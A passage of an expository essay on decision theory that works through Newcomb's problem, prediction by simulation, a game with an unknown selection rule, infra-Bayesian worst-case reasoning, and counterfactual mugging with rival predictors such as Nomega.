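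Suppose she expects to follow that policy. The wine is then safe, so if she is the real agent, drinking it gains her 1. If she is part of the predictor's forecast, her choice makes no difference, because the real agent will leave the wine alone whether or not it is poisoned. Drinking therefore looks better overall, so CDT doesn't allow the best policy.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* proves that different probabilities would not help if they meet two modest requirements. The agent must give some probability to being any exact copy of herself that might exist, and believe that her choice makes that copy more likely to do the same. She must also give zero probability to situations that can't arise under her policy. To avoid drinking, she would have to think the wine might be poisoned even though she was certain not to drink it.

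The results also require that the agent and her dependants randomise independently of each other. The paper gives an example in which copies share a random result and no assignment of probabilities makes CDT allow the best policy.

### Neal's argument from near-perfect prediction

In Neal's view, these two ways of predicting explain why Newcomb's problem divides people. A predictor that sorts people into categories can be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, but Neal thinks two-boxing is correct in that case. He argues that a predictor would have to simulate each participant's thoughts in detail to reach an accuracy of about 0.9999, because some people's choices depend on things that general patterns in other people's behaviour can't capture, such as whether a particular memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks in the middle of a calculation.

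Neal then assumes functionalism, the view that anything that works the same way as a conscious mind is itself conscious. A detailed simulation of a participant would then be conscious, and the participant couldn't tell whether she was the simulation. CDT therefore recommends taking one box when prediction is nearly perfect and both boxes when it relies on categories, and Neal considers both answers correct. Many people find one-boxing compelling when the predictor is almost never wrong. If accuracy that high requires simulation, their intuition no longer favours EDT over CDT.

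David Lewis, a leading defender of CDT, described simulation by an exact replica as the ideal way to predict someone's choice. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others discussed the method without noticing that the participant might be the replica.

One could object that simulation changes the problem. In the standard version, the boxes are already full or empty when the agent chooses, but an agent who might be a simulation can't be sure of that. Neal accepts that someone might rule out simulation for this reason, but he would then say that no valid Newcomb's problem has a nearly perfect predictor.

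It is also uncertain whether anyone could simulate a person this well. Quantum mechanics doesn't allow an unknown physical state to be copied exactly without disturbing the original, so a perfect simulation is impossible. An approximate simulation might be enough if thought depends only on coarser features of the brain, but nobody yet knows whether it does. Neal suspects that for some people, even a very good simulation would often choose differently from the original.

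The argument also depends on functionalism. If a simulation could act like a person without being conscious, a conscious participant would know she was real. Neal says he would then treat prediction by simulation like prediction by category, which means taking both boxes when the predictor's accuracy is 0.9999. His explanation of the one-boxing intuition would fail, even though the payoffs and the predictor's record would be the same.

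### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor that can't copy a brain exactly might run several simulations with random variations and go by the majority. Neal works out the case of three simulations, with an agent who randomises and takes one box with probability p each time, whether real or simulated. The predictor fills the box with probability

q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and the real agent's expected payoff is $1,000,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − p). This is highest when p is about 0.99983, at $1,000,000.08.

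By taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times, the agent gains an average of eight cents over always taking one box. She earns an average of 17 cents from the visible prize and loses about 8 cents because the other box is sometimes empty, which happens only if at least two of the three simulations also happen to take both. The gain is trivial, but it shows that the real and simulated agents can do better by not always acting alike.

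A CDT agent can reach the same policy from the inside. She gives a probability of 1/4 to being real and 3/4 to being one of the simulations. If she is simulated, her choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of one-boxing is therefore

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000,

which is zero at p ≈ 0.99983. If she expected to take one box more often than this, two-boxing would look better to her, and if she expected to do so slightly less often, one-boxing would.

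The same formula also makes two-boxing stable. If the agent expects always to take both boxes, p is zero and so is the chance that the other two simulations disagree. One-boxing then looks $250 worse, so she has no reason to change. She ends up with $1,000, like a CDT agent who has never thought about simulations. This can't happen with a single simulation, because her simulated choice always decides whether the box is full. CDT's recommendation of one box is therefore less secure than it seems in Neal's main case, which has only one simulation.

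### Predicting a program without running it

Neal notes that if the participant is a computer program, a predictor could duplicate it and run the duplicate on a faster machine. He sets this case aside because the standard problem is about people, and because it is unclear whether a program and its exact duplicate would be two conscious beings or one. But near-perfect prediction of a program does not always require simulating it. If a program runs an hour-long calculation and then returns "one box" whatever the result, anyone who reads the code can predict its choice with certainty without doing the calculation.

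Not every program allows such a shortcut. If the choice depends on every step of a long calculation, a predictor may have to carry out those steps, which amounts to running the program. Neal's claim about people could be true if human deliberation has no shortcuts either.

A few people, such as a philosopher who has defended two-boxing in print for forty years, are easy to predict without simulation. But she knows this about herself, so before she chooses, she can work out that the opaque box is probably empty. That violates Neal's condition that nothing a participant knows about herself should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy. His premise is therefore more plausible for people in a valid Newcomb's problem than for predictable agents in general.

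If the predictor only reads the agent's code and never simulates her, an agent who knows this knows that she is real. CDT then tells her to take both boxes, even if the predictor never errs. When a CDT agent does take one box, it is because she might be the simulation, not because the predictor is accurate. She takes one box, for example, when the predictor simulates half the time and is only 75% accurate.

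*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* offers a possible way out. Perhaps an agent should think she might be the prediction even when nobody is simulating her, because what matters is whether something behaves as she does. The paper's general method depends on this idea. In a prisoner's dilemma between twins with different-coloured shoes, an agent who looks down knows which twin she is, and CDT then tells her to defect. For CDT to allow cooperation, she must still give some probability to being the other twin, even though she can see she isn't wearing that twin's shoes. Similarly, an agent who is weighing up her options would have to give some probability to being a short proof about a program, even though a proof doesn't weigh up options.

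An FDT agent doesn't need to assign a probability to being the simulated copy. She treats the forecast and her own act as both depending on the output of her decision procedure, whether the predictor ran that procedure or reasoned about it. On the simulation approach, an agent's choice influences the forecast if she is the copy or the money she takes home if she is the real agent, but never both.

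A slight suspicion that the predictor runs a simulation of her is enough to make a CDT agent take one box. If she thinks it would run at most one simulation, she takes one box when the probability that it runs one is above 0.1% under thirding, or about 0.2% under halfing. If she is certain that it only reads her code, she takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000.

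## When the selection rule is unknown: equal chances, worst cases and sets of priors

To act on a slight suspicion about the predictor, an agent needs to assign it a probability. In the forum post *A Decision Problem*, she has no basis for one. Omega simulates the agent and offers $1,000 to either the simulation or the real agent. If the simulation gets the offer, the real agent receives $100 when the simulation accepts and $10,000 when it rejects. If the real agent gets the offer, she receives $1,000 when she accepts and nothing when she rejects. She knows these rules, but she doesn't know whether she is the simulation or how Omega decides which of them to ask. Omega may always ask the same one, toss a coin, or use any other probabilities.

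One commenter points out that the simulation is unnecessary. Omega plays one of two games, and the agent doesn't know which:

| | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | $100 | $1,000 |
| Reject | $10,000 | $0 |

The two versions are equivalent as long as the agent, if she were the simulation, would want the real agent to have the money.

### The 9.2% threshold

Suppose first that selection is independent, so that game A has the same probability a whatever the agent would do. Then:

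Accept: $100 × a + $1,000 × (1 − a) = $1,000 − $900 × a

Reject: $10,000 × a

Rejecting is worth more when a is above 1000/10900, or about 9.2%. If the games are equally likely, rejecting is worth $5,000 and accepting $550. CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT agents who use the same value of a make the same choice, because their choice neither affects nor indicates which game Omega is playing.

In the post's general form, the offer is $X and a number k greater than 1 sets the other prizes. Game A pays X/k for accepting and kX for rejecting, while game B pays X or nothing. Rejecting is then worth more when

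a > k / (k² + k − 1).

The threshold is 40% for k = 2 and about 1% for k = 100. With equal chances, the condition becomes k² − k − 1 > 0, so the agent should reject if k is above the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618. The commenter who worked this out wondered why the post didn't use payoffs with a neater answer. The golden ratio has no special meaning here, and slightly different prizes would give a different cutoff.

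If selection may depend on the agent's policy, she needs two probabilities. Let a₁ be the probability of game A for an agent who would accept, and a₂ the probability for one who would reject. Rejecting is worth more when

$10,000 × a₂ + $900 × a₁ > $1,000.

Accepting never pays more than $1,000, so rejecting is the better policy whenever a₂ is above 10%, however Omega treats people who accept.

Another commenter suggests a variant in which the agent doesn't know how much Omega is offering. If the simulation's answer earns her a prize, she must then accept or reject that prize too, and she can't tell it from the original $1,000. Always rejecting now earns nothing, because she turns down the $10,000 as well. If Omega starts with the simulation half the time and she accepts with probability p on each occasion, she expects

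½ × [pX + (1 − p) × p × kX + p² × X/k].

With the original figures, this peaks at about $1,528 when p = 5/9, compared with $550 for always accepting. Randomising helps because the agent gets the $10,000 only if the simulation rejects and the real agent accepts. Randomising is the best policy for any k above 2, even though this Omega isn't hostile.

### A predictor that minimises the reward

A hostile predictor that can foresee the agent's answer plays game A if she will accept and game B if she will reject, so she always faces the game that rewards the other answer. Against this predictor, accepting earns $100 and rejecting earns nothing. One commenter therefore recommends accepting, and compares the argument to the worst-case analysis that computer scientists apply to algorithms.

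The agent can guarantee herself more if she has a source of randomness that the predictor can't foresee. If she accepts with probability p, she expects:

Game A: $100 × p + $10,000 × (1 − p)

Game B: $1,000 × p

Raising p lowers the first value and raises the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. This happens at p = 10000/10900, or about 91.7%, where both games are worth about $917. Even a predictor that knows p exactly can't hold her below that figure.

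The predictor can still hold her to that figure by playing game A with probability 1000/10900, the threshold from before. Accepting and rejecting are then both worth $917, so nothing she does earns more. The statistician Abraham Wald proved a general link between strategies and priors in 1939. According to lecture slides from SIPTA, a society for research on imprecise probability, his theorem shows that varying the prior in a Bayesian analysis recovers every admissible strategy, meaning every strategy that no alternative dominates. The 91.7% policy corresponds to a prior of 9.2% for game A. But an agent with that prior would be indifferent between accepting, rejecting and randomising. The reason to randomise is the predictor's hostility, which a single fixed prior over the games leaves out.

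The guarantee fails if the predictor can foresee the result of the random draw. The predictor then plays game A each time she is about to accept and game B each time she is about to reject, so she expects only $100 × p. At p = 91.7% this is about $92, $8 less than she would get by always accepting. The commenter who proposed randomising thinks Omega probably could foresee the draw, since it can simulate the world.

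The agent still has reason to randomise even if the predictor will probably foresee the draw. Suppose a hostile predictor foresees it with probability f, and otherwise knows only p. Accepting 91.7% of the time is then worth about $917 − $826 × f, which is above $100 unless f is more than 0.99. Relative to that $100, the agent risks $8 to gain $817.

Omega might also be able to foresee draws inside its simulation but not in the real world. It would then play game A if the simulated draw came out as "accept", and otherwise make the offer to the real agent, whose own draw is independent. If it can't rerun the simulation until it gets the result it wants, she expects

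p × $100 + (1 − p) × $1,000 × p.

Her best policy is to accept 55% of the time, for an expected $302.50.

One commenter proposes a ruling that would prevent Omega from responding to the agent's policy. If Omega tries to predict whether she will accept, the prediction counts as the simulation's answer, and Omega has to pay at least $100. Omega has then already played game A, so it can't use the prediction to choose game B. This works if Omega predicts by simulating the agent, but if it only reads her code, nothing has accepted or rejected an offer, and Omega can still choose the game.

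### Arguments over what to assume

The simplest argument for equal chances is that the problem gives no reason to favour either game. Being indifferent between selection rules also gives equal chances, because the average of a is one half if every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

An opponent in the discussion asks why the agent should assign 50% instead of 0%, and whether she would change her answer if Omega also mentioned games C to K but never played them. With the standard payoffs, she could. Suppose these nine extra games have the same payoffs as game B. An agent who gives all eleven games equal chances puts game A at 1/11, or 9.1%, which is just below the threshold for rejecting. Accepting is worth $918 and rejecting $909, so she accepts. With eight extra games, game A would have a probability of 10% and she would reject, even though Omega behaves the same way however many games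 it mentions.

She could reply that ten games with identical payoffs are one game and should share one probability. That is sensible, but she must then decide which differences between games matter before she counts the games, and the principle of equal chances includes no rule for deciding this. If the extra games differed from game B by a dollar or two, it would be harder to say whether they were the same game.

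One defender of equal chances concedes that there is no good reason for 50%, and calls it a "fair Omega prior", borrowed from Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, where Omega plays no dirty tricks. Another commenter replies that this is "a different guy named Omega", since the post mentions no prediction or causal trickery. The borrowing is also weak because Omega is fair in those problems by following a rule that the agent knows. Here the agent doesn't know the rule, so an honest Omega could play game B every time.

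Still, rejecting can be the better choice even if Omega is probably not fair. Suppose the agent thinks that with probability h Omega is hostile and foresees her answer, and that otherwise it tosses a fair coin. Rejecting is worth $5,000 × (1 − h), and accepting is worth $100 × h + $550 × (1 − h), so rejecting is better unless h is above about 97.8%. If she instead worries that Omega always plays game B, she should accept once she thinks this is more than about 82% likely. This threshold is lower because an Omega that always plays game B pays $1,000 to anyone who accepts, while the hostile one pays only $100.

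Other commenters are more suspicious. One guesses that Omega prefers game B because it makes players feel bad. The same discussion includes an argument from experience that offers of free money are almost always tricks. On this view, the agent should expect no payment but accept anyway. Accepting entitles her to at least $100 in either game, so Omega would clearly be breaking its word if it didn't pay. If she rejected and got nothing, she could be told that it was game B.

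The defender of the fair prior agrees that this makes sense in the real world, but it changes the problem, since the post stipulates that Omega pays what the rules say. A swindler also needs little ability to predict. Someone who names the game only after hearing the answer can tell every accepter that it was game A and every rejecter that it was game B. Randomising doesn't protect the agent, because the swindler acts after the draw. The agent can then guarantee at most the $100 for accepting.

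One participant remarks that the dispute comes down to where priors come from, which Bayesian theory leaves open. Newcomb's problem raises the same question if the player isn't told the predictor's accuracy. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) answers it by basing the player's choice on her beliefs about the predictor's data. If she believes that the data make the predictor nearly omniscient, she should prefer one box. This gives each player a definite answer, but it can't settle a disagreement between two players who have different priors and no evidence.

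### Deciding with a set of priors

An agent who can't justify one prior could keep several and judge each policy by its lowest expected value among them. Such a set is called a credal set if it is closed and convex, which means that it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. Uncertainty to which an agent assigns no probabilities is known as Knightian uncertainty. In *A Decision Problem*, a credal set is a range of probabilities for game A:

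| Probability of game A | Accepting guarantees | Rejecting guarantees | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | $550 | $5,000 | Reject |
| 20% to 60% | $460 | $2,000 | Reject |
| 5% to 50% | $550 | $500 | Accept 91.7% of the time ($917) |
| 1% to 5% | $955 | $100 | Accept |
| 0% to 100% | $100 | $0 | Accept 91.7% of the time ($917) |

The first row is ordinary expected value and the last is complete ignorance. The agent rejects if the whole range is above 9.2%, accepts if it is all below, and randomises otherwise.

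The rule can sacrifice a lot of expected money for a small improvement in the guarantee. With a range of 9% to 90%, rejecting is better under nearly every prior in the set, but the agent randomises because that guarantees $917, while rejecting guarantees $900. If the games are in fact equally likely, she expects $917 when she could have expected $5,000 by rejecting. The lower end of 9% also has to be justified, which is no easier than justifying a single prior.

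Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that grew out of the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's research programme, builds a theory of learning on sets like these. The usual Bayesian results assume that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, argue that this assumption can fail when another party can predict the learner. An agent can't be expected to have a complete model of something more complex than herself, but she may know some facts about it, such as that it plays game A at least a fifth of the time. A hypothesis can include that fact and leave the rest open.

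An infra-Bayesian agent can assign probabilities to some hypotheses and assume the worst about others. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* distinguishes a classical mixture of hypotheses, which has weights, from a Knightian mixture, which has none and which the agent evaluates by its worst member. Suppose an agent combines the two, giving weight w to the hypothesis that Omega tosses a fair coin and the remaining weight to the hypothesis that Omega might do anything. Always rejecting is worth $5,000 × w + $0 × (1 − w), and accepting 91.7% of the time is worth $917 under either hypothesis. The agent therefore rejects if w is above about 18%, even though rejecting has the lower worst-case payoff.

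The order of moves matters as much here as it did with the random draw. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, treats a credal set as a game against an adversary. A bandit problem is one in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and sees what each choice brings. In one standard version that Kosoy reviews, nature can respond to earlier rounds but not to the learner's current choice, and the learner has to consider randomised policies. In the robust bandits that Kosoy and Pathak study, the learner picks an arm x, and the adversary then picks any distribution P from the set that the true hypothesis allows for that arm. An arm's value is

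v(x) = min E[r(x, y)],

where r is the reward, y is the outcome, and the minimum is over the distributions in the set. The best the learner can secure is the largest v(x). If accepting and rejecting are the arms and the set allows anything, this is $100. In the first version, it is $917.

Because each arm has its own set, the range of probabilities for game A can depend on what the agent does, so a hypothesis can describe policy-dependent selection. The learner need not work out which distribution the adversary will pick. Kosoy and Pathak measure her regret over T rounds as

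T × V − (expected total reward),

where V is the best guaranteed value under the true hypothesis. If Omega always plays game A between 20% and 60% of the time, V is $2,000, and a successful learner's average winnings will eventually be at least close to that. They may be higher, since Omega need not play at the bottom of its range. For a class of problems with linear rewards, Kosoy and Pathak give a learner that runs in polynomial time and whose total regret grows roughly with the square root of T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. They also show that several small generalisations are NP-hard, which means that probably no efficient algorithm can handle them. The guarantee is no help to an agent who meets Omega once.

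### How infra-Bayesianism represents a predictor

A set of environments that respond only to the agent's actions doesn't yet contain a predictor, which responds to her policy. Infra-Bayesians get around this with a device known as the Nirvana trick. They include one environment for each forecast the predictor might have made, and stipulate that the agent receives an infinite reward if she ever acts differently from the forecast. For an infallible predictor in the standard Newcomb's problem, this gives:

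| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | Infinite |
| Take both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 |

The worst case for one-boxing is $1,000,000 and the worst case for two-boxing is $1,000, so the agent takes one box. Cases in which the forecast is wrong have infinite entries, so they never set the minimum and don't affect the choice.

An agent can reach this result without pessimism. If a wrong forecast were infinitely bad and she judged each policy by its best case, she would still compare $1,000,000 with $1,000. An EDT agent who gives wrong forecasts zero probability makes the same comparison. The trick's success in Newcomb's problem is therefore not a reason to use worst-case reasoning when the selection rule is unknown.

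The trick can fail when both boxes are transparent and an infallible predictor follows the full-box rule. Suppose the agent's policy is to take one box if the second box is full and both if it is empty. In one environment in the set, the predictor forecasts that she would take both boxes if the second were full, so it leaves the second box empty. She takes both and gets $1,000. Her policy contradicts the forecast only when she sees a full box, which never happens in that environment, so she never collects the infinite reward. Her policy therefore guarantees her only $1,000, no more than always taking both boxes would.

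A small error rate fixes this. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, the agent has some chance of seeing a full box and contradicting the forecast. Any chance of an infinite reward makes the expected value infinite, so only the environment with the correct forecast remains as the worst case. Without errors, the problem violates pseudocausality, the condition that the environment not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of introductory posts, uses this condition in a theorem relating the best policy in an infra-Bayesian model to the best policy in the original problem. The series also works through XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging.

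Counterfactual mugging requires a special rule for updating. After seeing heads, the agent multiplies the value of the heads branch by its probability and adds, as a constant, what the tails branch contributed to her policy's expected value before the toss. Paying is then worth 0.5 × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950 and refusing is worth $0, exactly as before the toss, so she pays, as a UDT agent does.

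### The 2026 Newcomb experiment

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* reports what it describes as the first working implementation of such an agent for simple decision problems. In its Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The experimenters varied the predictor's accuracy α from 0.5 to 1 and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. If the agent takes one box with probability p, its expected reward is

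1 + 10 × (1 − α) + p × (20α − 11).

The last term changes sign at the threshold of α = 0.55, where every policy earns $5.50. The agent switched from taking two boxes to taking one there, and earned the highest possible average reward throughout.

The experiment shows that the program compares policies correctly when the predictor's forecast depends on the policy, but it does not test unknown selection. The agent's model contains the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and the paper says that "there is nothing to be learned". Because each policy has a single known environment, its worst case is its expected value, so any agent that maximised expected value over policies would have made the same choices.

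The paper's tests with unknown environments have no predictor. In one test, the first arm pays $1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays $1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least $0.40 per pull. The Bayesian agents in the comparison start out certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and the paper notes that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

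Another test measures how much an agent loses by being cautious. One arm gives a reward more often, but in a risky world it can also bring a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that believed only 1% were had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

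The Newcomb experiment would become a test of unknown selection if the agent knew only a range for α. Suppose the accuracy could be anything from 0.5 to 1. On average, always taking one box earns at least $5, always taking both earns at least $1, and taking one box half the time earns $5.50 at every accuracy. A worst-case agent that can randomise should therefore take one box half the time. An agent with a uniform prior over the same range should always take one box, for an expected $7.50. If the lower end of the range is above 0.55, both agents should always take one box.

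## Predictors that reward the opposite response

An agent who uses a prior over predictors, instead of assuming the worst, must decide which predictors to include. If she includes one that rewards one response, she could also include one that rewards the opposite. Forum writers have raised this mainly as an objection to paying in counterfactual mugging, but it also applies to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem.

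### The original counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) introduced the problem with heads and tails reversed from the version given earlier, so Omega asks for the $100 on tails and pays the $10,000 on heads. Omega is honest and predicts reliably. The agent first learns of the arrangement when Omega tells her that the coin has landed tails. As before, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth nothing.

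Nesov rules out several ways paying might be profitable. Omega will never come back, so the agent can't earn a reputation with it. The coin is deterministic, so even if quantum mechanics implies many parallel worlds, it lands tails in nearly all of them and no other version of her gets rich. She didn't know about the deal in advance, so she couldn't have signed a contract that would cost her $1,000 if she refused to pay.

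One commenter on Nesov's post suggests a more familiar case. A company sells $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize until only two remain, one of which must win. While you are out, your neighbour Bob buys one of them for you, and it loses. Two readers say you owe him $100. Others point out that you will see Bob again, and that he might have given you a winning ticket even if you wouldn't have repaid him for a losing one. In counterfactual mugging, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 only because Omega would not have given the $10,000 to someone who would refuse to pay.

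### Nomega

Another commenter describes a rival to Omega called No-mega, or Nomega, which is equally trustworthy. Nomega predicts what the agent would do if Omega asked her for the $100 and she had never met Nomega. Without asking her anything or offering her a choice, Nomega gives her $10,000 if she would refuse and nothing if she would pay.

Let o be the prior probability that the agent meets Omega and n the prior probability that she meets Nomega. Then:

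Policy of paying: $4,950 × o

Policy of refusing: $10,000 × n

Paying is the better policy only if n is below 0.495 × o. If she is certain to meet one or the other, this means the probability of meeting Nomega must be below 99/299, or about 33%. (The commenter who first worked this out got 9/29, by treating the payment to Omega as $1,000.) If she has a 50% chance of meeting each, the expected value is $2,475 for paying and $5,000 for refusing.

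Suppose that 600 people meet Omega and 300 meet Nomega. The coin lands heads for about 300 of those who meet Omega. If all 900 people would pay, those 300 receive $3,000,000 in total, the other 300 who meet Omega pay $30,000 in total, and Nomega gives nothing. If all 900 would refuse, Nomega gives away $3,000,000 and nobody pays. The refusers end up $30,000 ahead, although twice as many people meet Omega. Omega has to be much more common than Nomega for paying to be the better policy, because Omega rewards payers on only half of its tosses. If Nomega also tossed a coin and rewarded refusers only on heads, the threshold would be 0.99 × o.

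In a reply to the comment, Yudkowsky said that he would get the $10,000 only if Nomega predicted what he would do if he knew about Nomega. A policy can require an agent to pay Omega if she doesn't know about Nomega and to refuse if she does. But an agent who has already considered Nomega and given it a probability can choose only one response to Omega. If Nomega predicts that response, she can't collect both rewards.

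### Whether the objection proves too much

One could invent a similar rival for any problem. A predictor might pay $50,000 to everyone who would pay Omega, or to everyone who would defect in a prisoner's dilemma. The right rival could make an agent who counts such rewards do anything. A commenter on Nesov's post parodies this by adding "MetaOmega", which pays $10,000 whenever Nomega would have paid nothing, and another being that kills the family of anyone who isn't an "Alphabetic Decision Theorist". The commenter feels that Nomega is cheating, but admits having no formal way to tell legitimate decision problems from illegitimate ones.

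This shows that the mere possibility of a rival can't settle what to do, but the agent may still have to take rivals into account, because n may not be below 0.495 × o. Rivals are also a worse problem for UDT than for CDT or EDT. A UDT agent's answer changes with the list of predictors in her prior, whereas a CDT or EDT agent who has met Omega and is sure that she isn't a simulation refuses to pay, whatever other predictors she might have met.

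### Predictors that cancel out

One of the replies to the Nomega comment introduces Metanomega, which gives $10,000 to those who would pay Omega. If Metanomega has prior probability m, then:

Policy of paying: $4,950 × o + $10,000 × m

Policy of refusing: $10,000 × n

Paying is now better if n − m is below 0.495 × o. Nomega and Metanomega may therefore have to cancel almost exactly. Suppose Omega has a prior probability of one in a million and Metanomega one in a thousand. Refusing is then the better policy if Nomega is even 0.05% more likely than Metanomega. The more probability the agent gives to strange predictors relative to Omega, the more precisely they have to balance.

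A defender of paying could appeal to symmetry. For any predictor that treats payers and refusers differently, a possible dual does the reverse, and the agent seems to have no reason to think either more likely. Omega's dual is an impostor that makes the same speech but on heads pays those who would refuse. If the impostor's prior probability is d, and no other rivals remain, paying is worth $4,950 × o − $50 × d and refusing is worth $5,000 × d. Paying is better if d is below about 0.98 × o, so an honest Omega needs to be only about 2% more likely than the impostor.

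The problem stipulates that Omega is honest, but if the agent learns this only when she meets Omega, or from its record, a UDT agent can't use it to change her prior. If the honesty is already part of her prior, then some feature of the prior has broken the symmetry. A prior that favours honest predictors over dishonest ones might also break the symmetry in many other pairs, and the net effect of those pairs might not favour paying.

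### Whether Nomega is the more complex hypothesis

An agent could also give Nomega a lower probability because it takes longer to describe. *Pascal's Muggle* explains the conventional rule that each extra bit needed to specify a hypothesis halves its prior probability, so 20 extra bits divide it by 1,048,576. A description of Omega has to specify its offer. A description of Nomega has to include that same offer, because Nomega's forecast is about it, as well as Nomega's own rule for paying.

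Paying can be the better policy even if Nomega is only slightly more complex than Omega. If Nomega takes one more bit to describe, n is 0.5 × o, which is just too high for paying to be better. With two more bits, n is 0.25 × o, and paying is clearly better.

This seems to me the wrong place to stop, however, because Nomega's prize is not fixed at $10,000.

A 20-bit penalty would protect the policy of paying against prizes no larger than about $5.19 billion, and specifying a larger prize adds few extra bits to the hypothesis. Complexity therefore protects the policy reliably only if the agent's utility has an upper limit.

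A rival predictor's rule also doesn't have to mention Omega. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, imagines an agent whose prior gives a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake and richly reward any agent whose policy agrees with decision theories that update. A UDT agent with this prior refuses counterfactual muggings on Earth if the lizards' reward is worth more to her than the mugging. The lizards' rule could cover behaviour in many worlds. Its description then needn't single out Earth, so a preference for simple hypotheses does little to exclude it. Demski adds that if utilities are bounded, lizards who reward behaviour in many worlds arguably have less to offer for behaviour on Earth. But this limit may not help if they reward only agents who refuse counterfactual muggings everywhere.

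In the discussion of Demski's post, one reader objects that Lizard Worlds matter only if they outweigh the Anti-Lizard Worlds that punish the same behaviour. Demski concedes having overstated the point, but doubts that everything cancels. On Demski's revised view, a UDT agent with a broad prior not designed to deal with this problem will probably face many situations in which other possible worlds influence her more than what she knows about her own. Another reader argues that an agent with limited computing power should spend it on worlds that are more probable and easier to analyse, and that lizards with similar limits would have little reason to analyse ours. This is a practical reason to ignore the lizards, based on limited computing power rather than on UDT.

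### What meeting Omega shows

The most natural reply is that Omega has turned up and Nomega hasn't. The difficulty is that the agent has also learned how the coin landed. The author of *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* presents this as a dilemma. If the agent updates on meeting Omega, why doesn't she update on the coin as well? If she doesn't update, only her original prior matters. With equal priors for Omega and Nomega, the answer depends on where she stops:

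| What the agent updates on | Paying is worth | Refusing is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| Omega's presence | $4,950 | $0 |
| Omega's presence and the coin | −$100 | $0 |

Only the middle row favours paying, so a defender of paying needs a reason to stop there other than that it makes the problem easier to solve.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes when a UDT agent behaves as if she had updated. In its example, Omega asks for $10 if a coin lands on one side and pays $100 if it lands on the other. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega tosses it several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts.

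Suppose first that Omega forecasts what the agent would do after the particular demonstration she saw. She should then act just as if she had updated on the demonstration, and pay if the probability of the losing side is below 10/11. After nine demonstration tosses that all land on the losing side, that probability is 10/11 and she is indifferent. After ten, it is 11/12 and she refuses.

Suppose instead that Omega pays with a probability equal to her overall chance of paying, across all the demonstrations she might have seen. Let e be the probability of a particular demonstration. If she is willing to pay after seeing it, she loses at most $10 × e on average and expects to receive 0.5 × $100 × e = $50 × e more. She should therefore pay no matter what the demonstration shows, even if the coin has landed on the losing side a hundred times in a row.

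Demski and colleagues derive a general condition by splitting the expected utility of a response into branches, one for each observation:

E(U | response) = Σ P(observation | response) × E(U | response, observation)

The agent acts as if she had updated on an observation when her response to it has a negligible effect on the probabilities of the branches and on what she receives in other branches. If the prior includes Nomega, her response to Omega determines what she receives in the branch where she meets Nomega instead, so she can't treat Omega's presence as settled. She can treat it as settled if the prior includes neither Nomega nor any similar rival, because her response then affects nothing outside the Omega branches. So meeting Omega is a good reason to ignore Nomega only if Nomega already had little weight in the prior.

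### Pascal's wager and its many gods

Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because they would give up little and gain an infinite reward if God exists. A common objection is that some other god might reward disbelief. Nomega resembles this other god. An agent who resolves to pay Omega before meeting any predictor seems to make a similar wager on a being she has no evidence for.

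The comparison is imperfect because Pascal's reward is infinite. Any positive probability of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so comparing the probabilities of two such gods doesn't determine which to worship. Omega and Nomega offer finite sums, so the better policy does depend on which of them is more probable. The agent also can't stay neutral by declining to commit herself, because if that means she would refuse Omega, it is the response Nomega rewards.

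A reader of Demski's post asks why this should be a special problem for UDT, when any Bayesian agent might believe that a god will reward her after death for never eating apples. Demski replies that if an agent updates, evidence can lower the probability of such a god, a preference for simple hypotheses can count against it from the start, and people can correct the agent's estimates of the value of her actions. In Demski's view, none of these remedies solves the Lizard World problem for a UDT agent.

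Suppose an agent starts with a 50% probability for Lizard World and then sees evidence that is a million times more likely on Earth. If she updates, that probability falls to about one in a million. A UDT agent who sees the same evidence still gives the lizards' reward a weight of one half when she decides whether to pay Omega, because the lizards base the reward on what she would do after seeing this evidence.

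### Newcomb's Revenge

*Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (Schwarz, 2022) applies the same objection to one-boxing. Schwarz accepts that someone who knows in advance that she will face Newcomb's problem should bind herself to take one box, if she can. Wolfgang Spohn goes further and recommends that everyone become disposed to take one box, in case they ever face the problem. This disposition may seem to make a difference only in Newcomb's problem, where it pays.

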